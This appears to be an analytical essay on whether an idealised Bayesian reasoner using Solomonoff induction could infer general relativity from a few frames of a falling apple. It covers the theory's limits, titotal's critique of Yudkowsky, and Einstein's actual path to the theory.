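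Supporters have two main replies. The first is that the loss has a known limit. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives this limit for logarithmic loss, where a predictor loses more bits the lower the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. On any sequence, a Solomonoff predictor's loss exceeds a rival machine's by less than the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine imitate the rival. The second reply is Hutter's. He accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, but proposes placing all existing scientific knowledge before the new data. The combined sequence is then long, and any reasonable machine should give similar predictions. This is sensible advice for a scientist but much less useful for Yudkowsky's purposes, because the reasoner would start with that knowledge instead of inferring physics from a few frames.

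The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, thinks the problem is more serious. For any given sequence, there are two universal machines whose probabilities for it differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Even the predictions of two fixed machines need not converge with each other on every infinite sequence. Both machines do converge to the truth on data from a computable process, but this is guaranteed only in the long run.

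Sterkenburg also questions whether the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. The usual argument is that *M* gives short programs more weight and predicts well, so simplicity must be a guide to truth. He points out that the same family of predictors has other mathematical descriptions, in which the weights have no clear connection with program length. The predictor is guaranteed to succeed eventually because every computable process has some weight above zero, and he doesn't see what simplicity adds to this.

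Hutter's work partly answers this. Infinitely many processes share a total weight of at most one, so some must have tiny weights, and the bound grows as the weight of the true process shrinks. Hutter shows that no other simple, computable prior improves the bound by more than a constant. Simplicity may therefore affect how soon the predictor learns to predict well, even if it doesn't affect whether it eventually does. The argument about three frames is entirely about how soon, but with only three frames, a constant of a few thousand bits also matters a lot.

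A more basic assumption is that some computable process generates the data. Hutter regards this as safe, because a physical system that no computer could simulate would overturn a widely held thesis about computation. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate. It may matter less than it seems, since Hutter also proves that *M* predicts about as well as any computable mixture of theories even when the true process is not computable.

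### No computer can run it

No computer, however fast, can calculate *M* exactly, because it would have to determine which of infinitely many programs will eventually print the data, and some of them run forever without printing anything. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof, based on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can generate a sequence by computing, at each step, the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and then choosing a bit with a probability of no more than one half. A computer can generate this sequence, since it can run the predictor, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. So no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence.

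One can still approximate *M* by running more programs for longer, which gives an estimate that rises toward the true value. Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two rising numbers and may move either way as the calculation continues. The estimates eventually converge to the correct value, but nobody can tell from the calculation how close they are.

Solomonoff replied that his predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods, which would limit the length and running time of the programs and do better as computers improve. Sterkenburg objects that this standard hardly constrains the choice of method. For any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Every such method also loses the guarantee of universal success, which was the reason for admiring the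 ideal. Sterkenburg cites a further dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. If supporters answer the first objection by turning to computable approximations, they can't answer the problem of rival machines by saying that all the predictors eventually converge, because two computable approximations may not.

The objection seems right about the advice one can draw from the ideal, but it has less force against using the ideal as an upper limit, as Yudkowsky does. An engine designer can compare a real engine with a perfect one that nobody could build. But the comparison is informative only if real reasoners come close enough to the ideal that we can use it to tell them apart. Until recently, there was little theory about how the error bound changes when a predictor is slightly worse than the ideal.

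*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose average logarithmic loss exceeds the ideal's by at most *η* bits over an entire sequence. The predictor's extra squared error, when also averaged over all processes weighted by their prior probabilities, is small and proportional to *η*. For a single process *μ*, however, the extra error can be as large as *η* × 2^*K*(*μ*), up to a constant factor, and there are predictors that do this badly for infinitely many processes.

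Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening string a probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion. Suppose also that a copy of it is changed only to give 50–50 odds for each of the million bits after that opening. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and by the ideal predictor's probabilities the opening occurs in only about one in a billion sequences, so the average total added loss is about a thousandth of a bit. But in a world where that opening always occurs, the copy predicts all million bits no better than a coin toss, while the ideal predictor's total squared error could be as low as a few tens.

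This is a worst case, and a real predictor would have no reason to fail on the one sequence that matters. Still, any one world as detailed as ours has an extremely small prior probability, so a machine could be very close to the ideal on average and yet use the evidence in our world much less well. Li and Teng apply their results to neural networks trained to predict sequences, including a 2024 proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues to train networks on the output of short programs with limited running times. They conclude that adding examples of rare but important tasks to the training data should help, because the error bound for a task improves as its share of the training grows.

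Ordinary description length ignores running time, but a time-limited version measures the shortest program that prints the data within a given number of steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, another recent paper, describes an efficient method of sequence prediction that relies on the unproven assumption that computers can feasibly estimate this time-limited length.

Running time also came up in the argument about the apple. One participant noted that an ordinary computer probably can't simulate a complicated quantum system in a reasonable time, so a bounded version of the ideal would have to use an approximation to quantum physics that takes less computation. The defender answered that a reasoner needn't simulate everything, and could instead notice symmetries in its rough models and look for simple theories that share them. Human physicists have often worked this way. But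 Solomonoff's bound on how much data is needed no longer applies to a reasoner that relies on good heuristics to find a theory.

### Knowing every consequence in advance

Even if *M* were computable, the ideal would still require logical omniscience. With Solomonoff induction, though, it is easy to answer a question that troubles ordinary Bayesians, whether old evidence can support a new theory. Hutter points out that the prior probability of general relativity depends on its description length, regardless of what astronomers already knew about Mercury's orbit. If someone had built the anomaly into the theory by hand, the theory would be longer and its prior lower. This determines the prior, but it doesn't help a physicist who hasn't yet worked out what the theory implies for Mercury.

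*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models a reasoner that is still working things out. It presents a computable algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities the longer it runs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. Each statement corresponds to a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. Very roughly, the reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

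Suppose the reasoner is pricing statements like "this distant digit of pi is a 7" long before it can calculate the digits. If it kept the price at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would gain 20 cents a share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. To prevent this, the reasoner has to move its prices toward ten cents. It thus learns a sensible probability for a fact it has not calculated, though an ideal updater would already know it. The physicists in Yudkowsky's story could use a similar method for the cellular automata that take too long to run.

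Logical inductors can also learn from observation, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that they achieve a form of universal induction given enough computing time. But the criterion rules out only unlimited profits, so a logical inductor can make any finite number of bad predictions before it makes good ones. The criterion gives no figure like 2,770 for the expected number of errors, and no limit on the data or computing time needed.

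## The falling apple: could three frames suggest general relativity?

Yudkowsky writes on Read the Sequences that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would invent general relativity "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". It might prefer Newtonian mechanics, but Einstein's theory would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

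In Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other with a force *GmM*/*r*², where *m* and *M* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In general relativity, mass and energy curve space and time, and falling objects follow the curvature. The two theories make almost exactly the same predictions for an apple. This similarity is the main difficulty with the claim.

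### What "under consideration" could mean

On a weak reading, the claim is only that general relativity is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. For an ideal updater with Solomonoff's prior, this is true before the first frame, because the prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight, so the apple isn't needed to put the theory on the list. The weak reading is more informative for a bounded reasoner, which has to think of a hypothesis before it can weigh it. Such a reasoner might reach general relativity by exploring curved geometries, but it could do that without seeing the frames.

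On a strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim, the frames make general relativity a hypothesis worth taking seriously. A computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked a version of this claim in a 2023 essay. He took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of an apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity nearly as probable. He admits that other readings are possible, but he thinks the test is whether the frames provide knowledge that somebody could use, since a monkey at a typewriter could also write down Newton's equations.

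His second condition is probably stricter than Yudkowsky intended, since Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence *might* guess the theory from one frame. One of titotal's readers also pointed out that when a reasoner has a very long list of hypotheses, even the leading one could have a small probability. So a serious contender here means any hypothesis with a probability of at least 1%.

### What three positions reveal

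Suppose the webcam records 30 frames a second and the apple starts from rest in the first one. In the next two frames it has fallen 5.5 and 21.8 millimeters. The acceleration shows up in the second difference of the positions, which for a constant acceleration *g* is

*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁ = *g* × (1/30)² = *g*/900 ≈ 10.9 mm

If 480 rows of pixels cover one meter, a pixel is about two millimeters high. A good program might locate the apple to within a quarter of a pixel, or 0.5 mm. The errors in the three positions combine to √(1 + 4 + 1) × 0.5 mm, or about 1.2 mm. The reasoner therefore knows *g* to about 11%, which is precise enough to show clearly that the apple is accelerating.

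With no ruler or clock in view, the reasoner knows only that the apple accelerates at about five pixels per frame per frame, not the value of *g* in meters per second squared. It also can't check that the acceleration is constant, because any three positions exactly fit some constant acceleration. It would need a fourth frame for that, as the physicists in the story did.

At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newtonian gravity are of order *GM*/*rc*², where *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius and *c* is the speed of light. This is about 7 parts in 10 billion, which would change the second difference by about 7.6 × 10⁻¹² meters, less than a tenth of the width of an atom.

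When two hypotheses predict values that differ by *δ*, and the measurement has a normally distributed error of size *σ*, the expected evidence for the true one is

*δ*² / (2*σ*² ln 2) bits

With *δ* = 7.6 × 10⁻¹² m and *σ* = 1.2 × 10⁻³ m, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits. At this rate, the reasoner would have to watch apples fall for more than 100 million years to collect one bit.

Even this figure is too generous, because it assumes that the reasoner already knows the Earth's mass and radius to about ten digits and can therefore calculate the *g* that Newton's theory predicts. Otherwise *g* is a free parameter, and a Newtonian can account for the correction by changing *g* by 7 parts in 10 billion. Other effects depend on the apple's speed, but these are of order *v*²/*c*², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ by the third frame.

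### The prior decides between Newton and Einstein

The frames can raise the probability of both Newtonian gravity and general relativity, and lower that of hypotheses on which apples hover or drift. But they leave the ratio between the two theories' probabilities almost unchanged. General relativity can therefore become a serious contender only if Newtonian gravity also becomes probable and the two have similar priors.

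Suppose the frames have somehow brought the probability of Newtonian gravity to 10%. The table shows the probability of general relativity for several differences in program length between the two theories, assuming the rest of the program is the same.

| Extra length of general relativity | Its probability after the frames |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| 3 bits | 1.25% |
| 10 bits | 0.01% |
| 100 bits | about 1 in 10³¹ |

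To reach 1%, general relativity could be at most three bits longer, which is less than one character of ordinary program text.

Some people think the difference could be that small or even favor Einstein. One physicist who replied to titotal noted that Einstein's field equations fit on a single line:

*R*μν − ½*Rg*μν + Λ*g*μν = *κT*μν

The left side of Einstein's equations describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. He suggested that Newton's law may look shorter only because people treat flat space as needing no description. A mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as natural.

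titotal answered that Newton's law still takes far fewer symbols, and that Einstein's equations get ugly when written out in full. Anyone who had to simulate an apple falling in a room would use neither theory and would simply program a constant acceleration. His opponent replied that this confuses a law that is quick to run with a law that is short to state.

That reply is right that Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. But the prior depends on the length of the whole program, which includes instructions for solving the equation as well as the equation itself. Nobody in the exchange counted those instructions for either theory, and it would be surprising if the totals came within three bits of each other. The physicist declined to defend the claim about three frames. He thought it might be an overstatement, and it didn't matter to anything he cared about.

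titotal accepts that general relativity could be the simpler choice for someone who, like Einstein, already knew the laws of electricity and magnetism and the evidence about the speed of light. A reasoner that has seen only a falling apple lacks this knowledge.

### Does anything in view show that masses attract?

So far the calculation has assumed that Newtonian gravity reaches a probability of 10%. Most of titotal's essay argues that the frames wouldn't raise it that high. The frames show an object accelerating downwards, but not what causes the acceleration. The camera might be in a spaceship speeding up at a constant rate. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or a pull that depends on some hidden property like electric charge. Or perhaps objects just accelerate unless something stops them.

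To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner has to suppose an enormous object out of view. titotal estimates that it would be about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in the picture, with its center six or seven orders of magnitude farther away. He thinks Occam's razor counts heavily against such an object.

This overstates the penalty. Program length penalizes complexity, and an enormous object need not be complicated. A program can specify a mass of about 10²⁵ kilograms in perhaps ten bits, because it needs only the exponent and a rough leading digit. Another reader remarked that any sensible reasoner will expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture. Still, the hypothesis of a constant downward acceleration needs just one number, while Newton's needs a law of attraction and a planet to arrive at the same number. The extra parts don't explain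 the three frames any better.

titotal also asks why the force should vary as 1/*r*² rather than 1/*r*³, or why it should vary with distance at all. Across a view one meter high, the inverse-square law makes gravity about 3 parts in 10 million stronger at the bottom than at the top. An inverse-cube law makes it nearly 5 parts in 10 million stronger. Neither difference is detectable when the error in *g* is 11%. Some of his readers replied that the inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because a constant total influence spreads over a sphere whose surface grows as the square of its radius. He agreed that this makes the law worth considering, but asked where the frames show that gravity varies with distance.

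Einstein made the likeness between gravity and acceleration a starting point for his theory, and a clever reasoner could notice it too. But the likeness depends on all bodies falling at the same rate, whatever they are made of. One apple can't show that, so the spaceship helps Yudkowsky less than it might seem to.

### Two apples and an arithmetical slip

Two apples side by side would show it a little better, but titotal argues that they would also count against Newton. Masses that attract each other should move closer together, but the apples would appear to fall in parallel. For two 0.1-kilogram apples half a meter apart, he gives the force between them as about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons and the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² meters per second squared. He says they would take five days to collide in empty space.

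The force is about right (a more exact figure is 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons), but he forgot to divide it by the mass. Dividing by 0.1 kilograms gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ meters per second squared, and the apples would meet in about 1.2 days. In ten seconds, each would move about 1.3 nanometers, not the tenth of a nanometer he gives. His conclusion still holds, because over three frames the attraction changes the second difference for each apple by only 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ meters, thousands of times less than the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction, and the flow of air between two apples might even draw them together.

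The parallel fall is only weak evidence against Newton, because a reasoner that has never measured *G* doesn't know how strong the attraction between the apples should be. For apples of this mass, the effect would be visible over three frames only if *G* were about 30 billion times its real value. The frames rule out values that large but have almost no bearing on smaller ones.

The reasoner couldn't work out the masses from the picture either. One reader of the essay noted that, as far as the reasoner knows, the apple might be as light as a helium balloon.

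### Two pictures with no gravity in them

titotal opened his essay with a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and he invited readers to look for a route from them to general relativity. Near the end he revealed that both were computer graphics, and that the programs behind them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reader added that the frames might equally come from a hand-drawn animation that follows no physics at all.

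His opponents made three points in reply. The first was that graphics software is complicated, so a program containing it and a detailed model of an apple may be longer than one containing the laws of physics. This could be true, but the physics program also needs a scene and a bridge rule, and nobody knows which full program is shorter.

They also argued that because somebody made these pictures, an ideal reasoner should favor universes that can produce intelligent beings who draw apples. A related argument is that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain real apples or grass, because stable atoms and chemistry depend on quantum mechanics. With unlimited computing power, a reasoner might work out which simple laws lead to living things and give those laws more weight. This is probably the best argument for an ideal updater, because it uses evidence that no measurement of the fall would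 include. But it supports quantum mechanics much better than it supports general relativity. Newton's law seems to provide all the gravity an apple needs, and titotal doubts that apples need general relativity at all.

The third point was that a real photograph may contain traces of physics that a rendered image lacks.

### What else a photograph contains

Describing the apple as one moving point leaves out nearly everything in the video. If the apple turns a little between frames, for instance, marks near the middle move farther across the picture than marks near the edge. On an apple with a radius of 35 mm that turns by five degrees, a mark at the center moves about 3.1 mm, while one that starts 60 degrees around the side moves 1.4 mm. Other marks disappear around one edge, and new ones come into view at the other. titotal accepts that a reasoner could infer from two such frames that the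 apple is a solid object in three dimensions.

One defender thought a patient programmer from an alien universe could get that far with a single frame. The programmer would try short programs that trace rays of light through a simple scene, such as a red sphere above a green plane under a lamp. Such a program might describe the shading in fewer bits than one that treated the image as a flat painting. The programmer would then adjust the scene until the match stopped improving and look for patterns in the remaining errors.

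Another participant objected that structure is not the same as meaning. He described a megabyte of readings from a machine, in which a program could easily find repeated four-byte entries that change slowly. The entries might be temperatures or distances, and nobody could tell which without the right calibration table. The objection applies more strongly to inferring the names of things than to inferring their geometry, since a reasoner can work out that a surface is round without knowing that it is called "red".

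Readers commenting on *That Alien Message* also tried to list what an AI could learn from a video of a falling rock. They suggested the density of the air, from small departures from uniform acceleration, and the composition of the light source, from its spectrum. The density of the air would be hard to find from three frames, because by the third frame air resistance on an apple is only about a two-thousandth of its weight, and the uncertainty in *g* is more than 200 times larger than that effect.

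The grass has a different problem. A thin blade that sticks out horizontally sags at its tip by approximately

*wL*⁴ / 8*S*

where *L* is its length, *w* is its weight per unit of length and *S* is its stiffness. A photograph shows the sag and the length, and therefore the ratio of weight to stiffness. If gravity were twice as strong and the blade twice as stiff, the photograph would be the same. The blade may also have grown in a curve, or the wind may be bending it. titotal thinks that several blades together might suggest a downward force, but the density of the grass and the internal structure that keeps it upright would remain unknown. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the reasoner would get from there to general relativity.

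### From light to relativity

The most promising route starts with color rather than the apple's fall. A lens bends different colors by slightly different amounts, which leaves colored fringes around the edges of objects. From these fringes, a reasoner might infer that the camera's three color channels respond to different varieties of the same thing. If it could work out how the brightness of sunlight varies with frequency, it might recognize the characteristic glow of a hot body. Physicists before 1900 couldn't explain that glow, and their attempts led to quantum theory. A good theory of light would also lead to the equations of electromagnetism, which contain a fixed speed. Those equations keep their form for all uniformly moving observers only if space and time obey special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, which leaves out gravity. The last step would be to combine special relativity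 with whatever makes the apple fall.

The reasoner runs into trouble early, when it tries to work out the spectrum of the light. Each color channel adds up the light over a broad band of frequencies, so a pixel provides only three numbers. An unknown surface may reflect the three bands in any proportions, so almost any light source could produce those numbers. The reasoner doesn't know the frequencies of the filters either. With many pixels and some assumptions about surfaces it could do better, but titotal seems right that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three broad readings. A prism in front of the camera would change this by spreading the frequencies across different pixels.

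A reasoner could also reach special relativity without a spectrum. If the laws of physics are the same for all uniformly moving observers and have no preferred direction, then, with a few other mild assumptions, space and time must be either Newton's or those of special relativity, in which nothing can exceed some maximum speed. A reasoner that cared about symmetry would find both possibilities quickly and have good reason to keep both in mind. The video would hardly help it choose between them, because light crosses a ten-meter scene in about 33 nanoseconds, a millionth of the interval between frames.

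From special relativity the route continues through quantum theory, which represents each force by a particle. A long-range force that attracts everything would need a particle of a particular kind, with a spin of 2, and the simplest consistent theory of such a particle behaves like general relativity. A superintelligence could plausibly follow this chain of reasoning. If it did, general relativity would be under consideration in more than the trivial sense, because it would be one of a small number of natural theories of gravity. I doubt that anyone can rule this out — and it is

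 probably the best defense of Yudkowsky's sentence. Almost all of the work, however, comes from mathematics and a preference for symmetry. The apple contributes the fact that something makes objects fall.

### Could only a few short programs fit?

Defenders can reply that underdetermination matters less than it seems, because most of the rival explanations are long. Suppose the three frames hold a million bits after compression. There are fewer than 2^900,001 programs of up to 900,000 bits, so the chance that any of them would print a given random string of a million bits is less than one in 2^99,998. A program that saves 100,000 bits therefore almost certainly captures some real structure in the video. A list of the pixel values saves no bits, so it can be ruled out.

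This argument works against programs that fit by luck, but it doesn't help choose among programs that share the same structure. Suppose a program describes the apple, the grass and the camera correctly and includes a constant downward acceleration. If the acceleration were replaced with Newton's law and a planet, or with Einstein's equations and a planet, all three versions would save almost the same number of bits on the pixels. The saving shows that the description of the scene is good, but the choice among the three laws still depends on the prior.

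One reader of the story proposed showing a picture of bent grass or three frames of a ball to a computable approximation of the ideal reasoner, to see whether it would arrive at general relativity. Yudkowsky answered that any AI good enough for this test would be extremely dangerous unless its makers had already solved the problem of making it friendly. A weaker program would be safer to test, but its failure wouldn't refute a claim about a superintelligence.

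### What Cavendish's balance added

Another reader objected that a single image can't show how something behaves when conditions change, and that learning about gravity requires dropping a rock and comparing it with one that nobody dropped. The attraction between ordinary objects is a good example, since people eventually measured it in a laboratory. *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (Cavendish, 1798) reported the result, using a method that the geologist John Michell had devised but died before he could use. A six-foot wooden arm hung from a wire with a small lead ball at each end, and a large lead ball of about 160 kilograms stood near each small one. If lead attracts lead, the arm should turn until the twist in the wire balances the attraction.

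The attraction gives each small ball an acceleration of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ meters per second squared. Over three frames of video, that would change the second difference by about a quarter of a nanometer. But a thin wire resists twisting so weakly that the arm takes many minutes to swing back and forth. If one full swing takes a time *T*, a steady acceleration *a* shifts the resting position by

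*aT*² / 4*π*²

With a *T* of 15 minutes, the shift is about 4 millimeters, some 18 million times larger than the effect in the video. (titotal says the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree. That would move its end by less than a thousandth of a millimeter, so his figure must be far too small.)

Cavendish could also move the large lead balls to the other side of the small ones, which reverses the attraction and shifts the arm by about 8 millimeters. The effect of a steady draft or a crooked wire would not reverse. If each reading had the webcam's error of half a millimeter, the two readings would provide roughly 100 bits of evidence that the arm responds to the position of the lead, while the apples provided practically none. Cavendish enclosed his apparatus to keep out air currents, which would have masked the attraction between the apples.

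An observer can learn from such an experiment without performing it. A superintelligence that watched a video of Cavendish at work would receive the same 100 bits. Useful comparisons sometimes occur naturally too, and Newton found his law with the help of the Moon and planets, which nobody could move. The apple video lacks a comparison in which the rival hypotheses predict visibly different things. Someone who can choose what to do next can create one, much as a good player of twenty questions chooses a question that splits the remaining possibilities.

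Even Cavendish's balance couldn't distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's, because their predictions for it are nearly identical. Distinguishing them took precise astronomy, above all measurements of Mercury's orbit and of the bending of starlight at the 1919 eclipse.

### Is intelligence or data the limit?

The apple has become a test case in a wider argument about how much a very intelligent AI could discover by thought alone. titotal concludes that deduction requires observations "fit for purpose", often from equipment built to answer the question. Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much information existing observations contain. Both can be right, because intelligence helps in some situations and not in others.

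Suppose one reasoner eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation, and a less efficient one eliminates a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the first needs about 30 observations and the second about 72. The second needs about 2.4 times as many observations however many hypotheses they start with. But when the evidence can't distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, the better reasoner has no advantage.

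Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between the two in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed asking how much more intelligence helps with a task when other factors, such as data and the speed of experiments, also limit progress. His example of missing data is particle physics, which has many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. He was more optimistic about the long run, because intelligence can also be used to get around such limits, for instance by inventing better experiments.

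Cavendish's balance supports this view, because the ingenuity that turned an undetectable effect into one of several millimeters went into producing new data. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also use experimental data. After they gain access to the aliens' network, they read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the aliens did.

One critic of titotal's approach argues that anyone assessing the danger from a hostile AI should assume difficult conditions and a capable opponent, and shouldn't take comfort from the limits of one scenario. titotal largely agrees about the scenario, and writes that no real artificial general intelligence would be anywhere near as constrained as his reasoner with two or three frames. An AI with access to a library could read about general relativity instead of having to infer it from an apple.

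## How much evidence Einstein had for general relativity

Einstein had to work out general relativity himself, but he had far more evidence than a falling apple would provide. He could draw on centuries of astronomy, the theory of electricity and magnetism, and his own special relativity. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein used evidence unusually well, though still far less efficiently than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. How good an example he is of using evidence well depends on what he knew, when he knew it, and how often he was confident but wrong.

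### The argument from Einstein's confidence

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington organized expeditions to photograph stars near the Sun during an eclipse. General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity bends their light by a particular amount. When someone asked Einstein what he would do if the photographs didn't match the prediction, he is supposed to have answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct."

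Yudkowsky defends this answer in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), the Read the Sequences essay with the 27-bit example. He concludes that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single out the right theory when the equations first occurred to him, because he did single it out. It would be a strange coincidence if he had had only just enough. If general relativity takes 29.3 bits to single out, then 29.5 bits would justify a confidence of only about 55%, and few people would happen to have an amount so close to the minimum. Since human brains waste evidence, Einstein probably had much more than an ideal updater would need to be nearly certain.

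The sequel, *Einstein's Speed* on Read the Sequences (2008), explains where this evidence might have come from. Almost the only direct data were observations of Mercury's orbit, which, as far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used only at the end. But Einstein had also learned from other laws of physics what such laws tend to be like. In Bayesian terms, he had a prior over kinds of law, and his knowledge of mechanics and electromagnetism had already narrowed it. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein spent several years in armchair reasoning without making a mistake that took further experimental evidence to correct.

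The argument is right about what a reliable method needs. A single success, however, doesn't show that the method behind it was reliable.

### Many confident theorists

The economist Robin Hanson made this objection soon after the first essay appeared. He wrote that most theorists think they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein could have been one of the few who got lucky. One of many examples of a wrong theory is William Thomson's 1867 proposal that atoms were vortices in the ether. Physicists worked on this elegant idea for over twenty years before they lost confidence in it.

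Yudkowsky replied that Einstein had already been "lucky" once, with special relativity, and that theorists don't propose quintillions of wrong theories for every right one. Even if they propose ten wrong theories for every right one, the theorists who succeed must have had a great deal of evidence.

An example shows how much each side gets right. Suppose 1,000 theorists each choose one theory out of 100 million, and all say they are certain. Ten have 34 bits of evidence for their theory, which justifies 99.4% confidence. The other 990 have 20 bits, which justifies about 1%.

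| Evidence | Theorists | Expected number right once | Expected number right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 990 | 10.3 | 0.1 |
| 34 bits | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

About 20 theorists are right, and half of them didn't have enough evidence to be certain. Learning that a theorist was right therefore raises the probability that he was well informed from 1% to about 49%. Yudkowsky is correct that none of these people succeeded by blind luck, since a group of 1,000 blind guessers would produce a right answer only about once in 100,000 attempts. But 20 bits of evidence are enough to explain a success, though 13 bits too few to justify 99% confidence.

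If a theorist is right a second time, and the two successes are independent, the probability that the theorist is well informed rises to about 99%. This supports Yudkowsky's first reply, as long as we also count the times Einstein was confident and wrong. Yudkowsky warns that history mostly remembers those who got to the truth first, and tells readers not to forget the cases where armchair reasoning failed.

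### The idea of 1907

Einstein's work on gravity began with a review article. In Newton's theory the Sun's pull acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity because observers share no single "now". Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that this seemed easy to fix by letting gravity travel at a finite speed, as electromagnetic effects do. There were many ways to do this, all of which changed Newton's predictions only slightly, and Norton calls this "a surfeit of good solutions". Leading thinkers such as Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski saw no major problem.

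Einstein noticed that in these theories a body moving sideways falls slightly more slowly than one that is dropped. The difference was too small to measure, and other physicists ignored it, but it bothered Einstein because he thought all bodies should fall exactly alike.

Bodies fall alike because their *inertial mass*, which is their resistance to acceleration, equals their *gravitational mass*, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on them. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, reports that Newton confirmed this equality to one part in a thousand, Laplace to one part in ten million, and Eötvös to one part in a billion. Norton (1985), in *What was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence*, describes the equality as an unexplained coincidence that Einstein decided to build on. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that something pulls through empty space with constant acceleration.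 Everything the physicist releases falls to the floor at the same rate, just as in a gravitational field, and Einstein proposed that there *is* a gravitational field in the box. From this he deduced that gravity slows clocks and bends light.

This one fact could provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a rival theory treats every ratio of the two masses from 0 to 2 as equally likely. The chance that the ratio lies within a billionth of 1 is then one in a billion, so Eötvös's result gives about 30 bits in favor of a theory that requires the ratio to be 1, more than the 27 bits in Yudkowsky's example. But a Newtonian can also require it by using the same mass in both places, which if anything makes the theory shorter. The finite-speed theories also survived, because their departures from equality were too small to detect. Einstein rejected them because he expected an exact law, so his preference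 came from his prior and not from a measurement.

### The wrong theory of 1913

By the summer of 1912 Einstein suspected that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Grossmann found the *Riemann curvature tensor*, a set of quantities that describes how space and time curve at each point. He used it to derive an expression that, according to Norton, is almost the one in the final theory. But he and Einstein dropped the expression because they believed it didn't give Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging, as it is around the Sun. They believed this partly because Einstein expected space around the Sun to be flat, whereas in the final theory it is curved.

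In 1913 they published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. It had ten complicated equations that held only in certain coordinate systems. Norton notes in a summary of his later research that the theory contradicted the equivalence principle, Einstein's starting point, and that Einstein had reached its equations through the conservation of energy and momentum. Einstein also devised an argument that equations of the kind he later adopted were inadmissible. Janssen writes in *'No Success Like Failure . . .'* that by the end of 1914 Einstein felt so sure of the Entwurf theory that he published a long exposition of it.

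This is a serious problem for the argument from confidence. Einstein was confident in both 1914 and 1915, with essentially the same observations, but his 1914 equations were wrong. In the example of the 1,000 theorists, one confident failure lowers the probability that someone with two successes is well informed from 99% to about 35%. The example shows why Einstein's failures have to count, but it is crude because it treats a theorist's evidence as fixed, and he understood his problem much better after the failure than before it.

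Einstein was also lucky with eclipses. In August 1914 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to the Crimea to measure the bending of starlight, but war broke out and the Russians interned him. Einstein's Entwurf theory predicted only half the bending that general relativity does, so accurate photographs would have contradicted it. If Einstein had given his reply about the good Lord before that eclipse, he would have been wrong.

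In the summer and fall of 1915, Einstein lost faith in his earlier theory of gravity because it gave the wrong result for Mercury, it didn't extend the relativity of motion to rotation, and his argument that its equations were the only possible ones had failed. He went back to equations that hold in every coordinate system. In November he sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks, while the mathematician David Hilbert worked on the same problem. The last paper, on November 25, contained the equations physicists use today.

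Yudkowsky's claim about mistakes is therefore literally defensible but misleading. Einstein spent more than two years on a wrong theory. He needed no new observations to abandon it, but one of his reasons was an old observation, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made much the same point in a comment on *Einstein's Speed*.

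Not all of Einstein's guiding ideas were correct. Yudkowsky says that Einstein set out to do away with absolute acceleration, just as he had done away with absolute speed. Janssen shows that Einstein tried several ways of doing this between 1907 and 1918, and all of them failed. Some motion is still absolute in general relativity, and Einstein had accepted this by about 1920.

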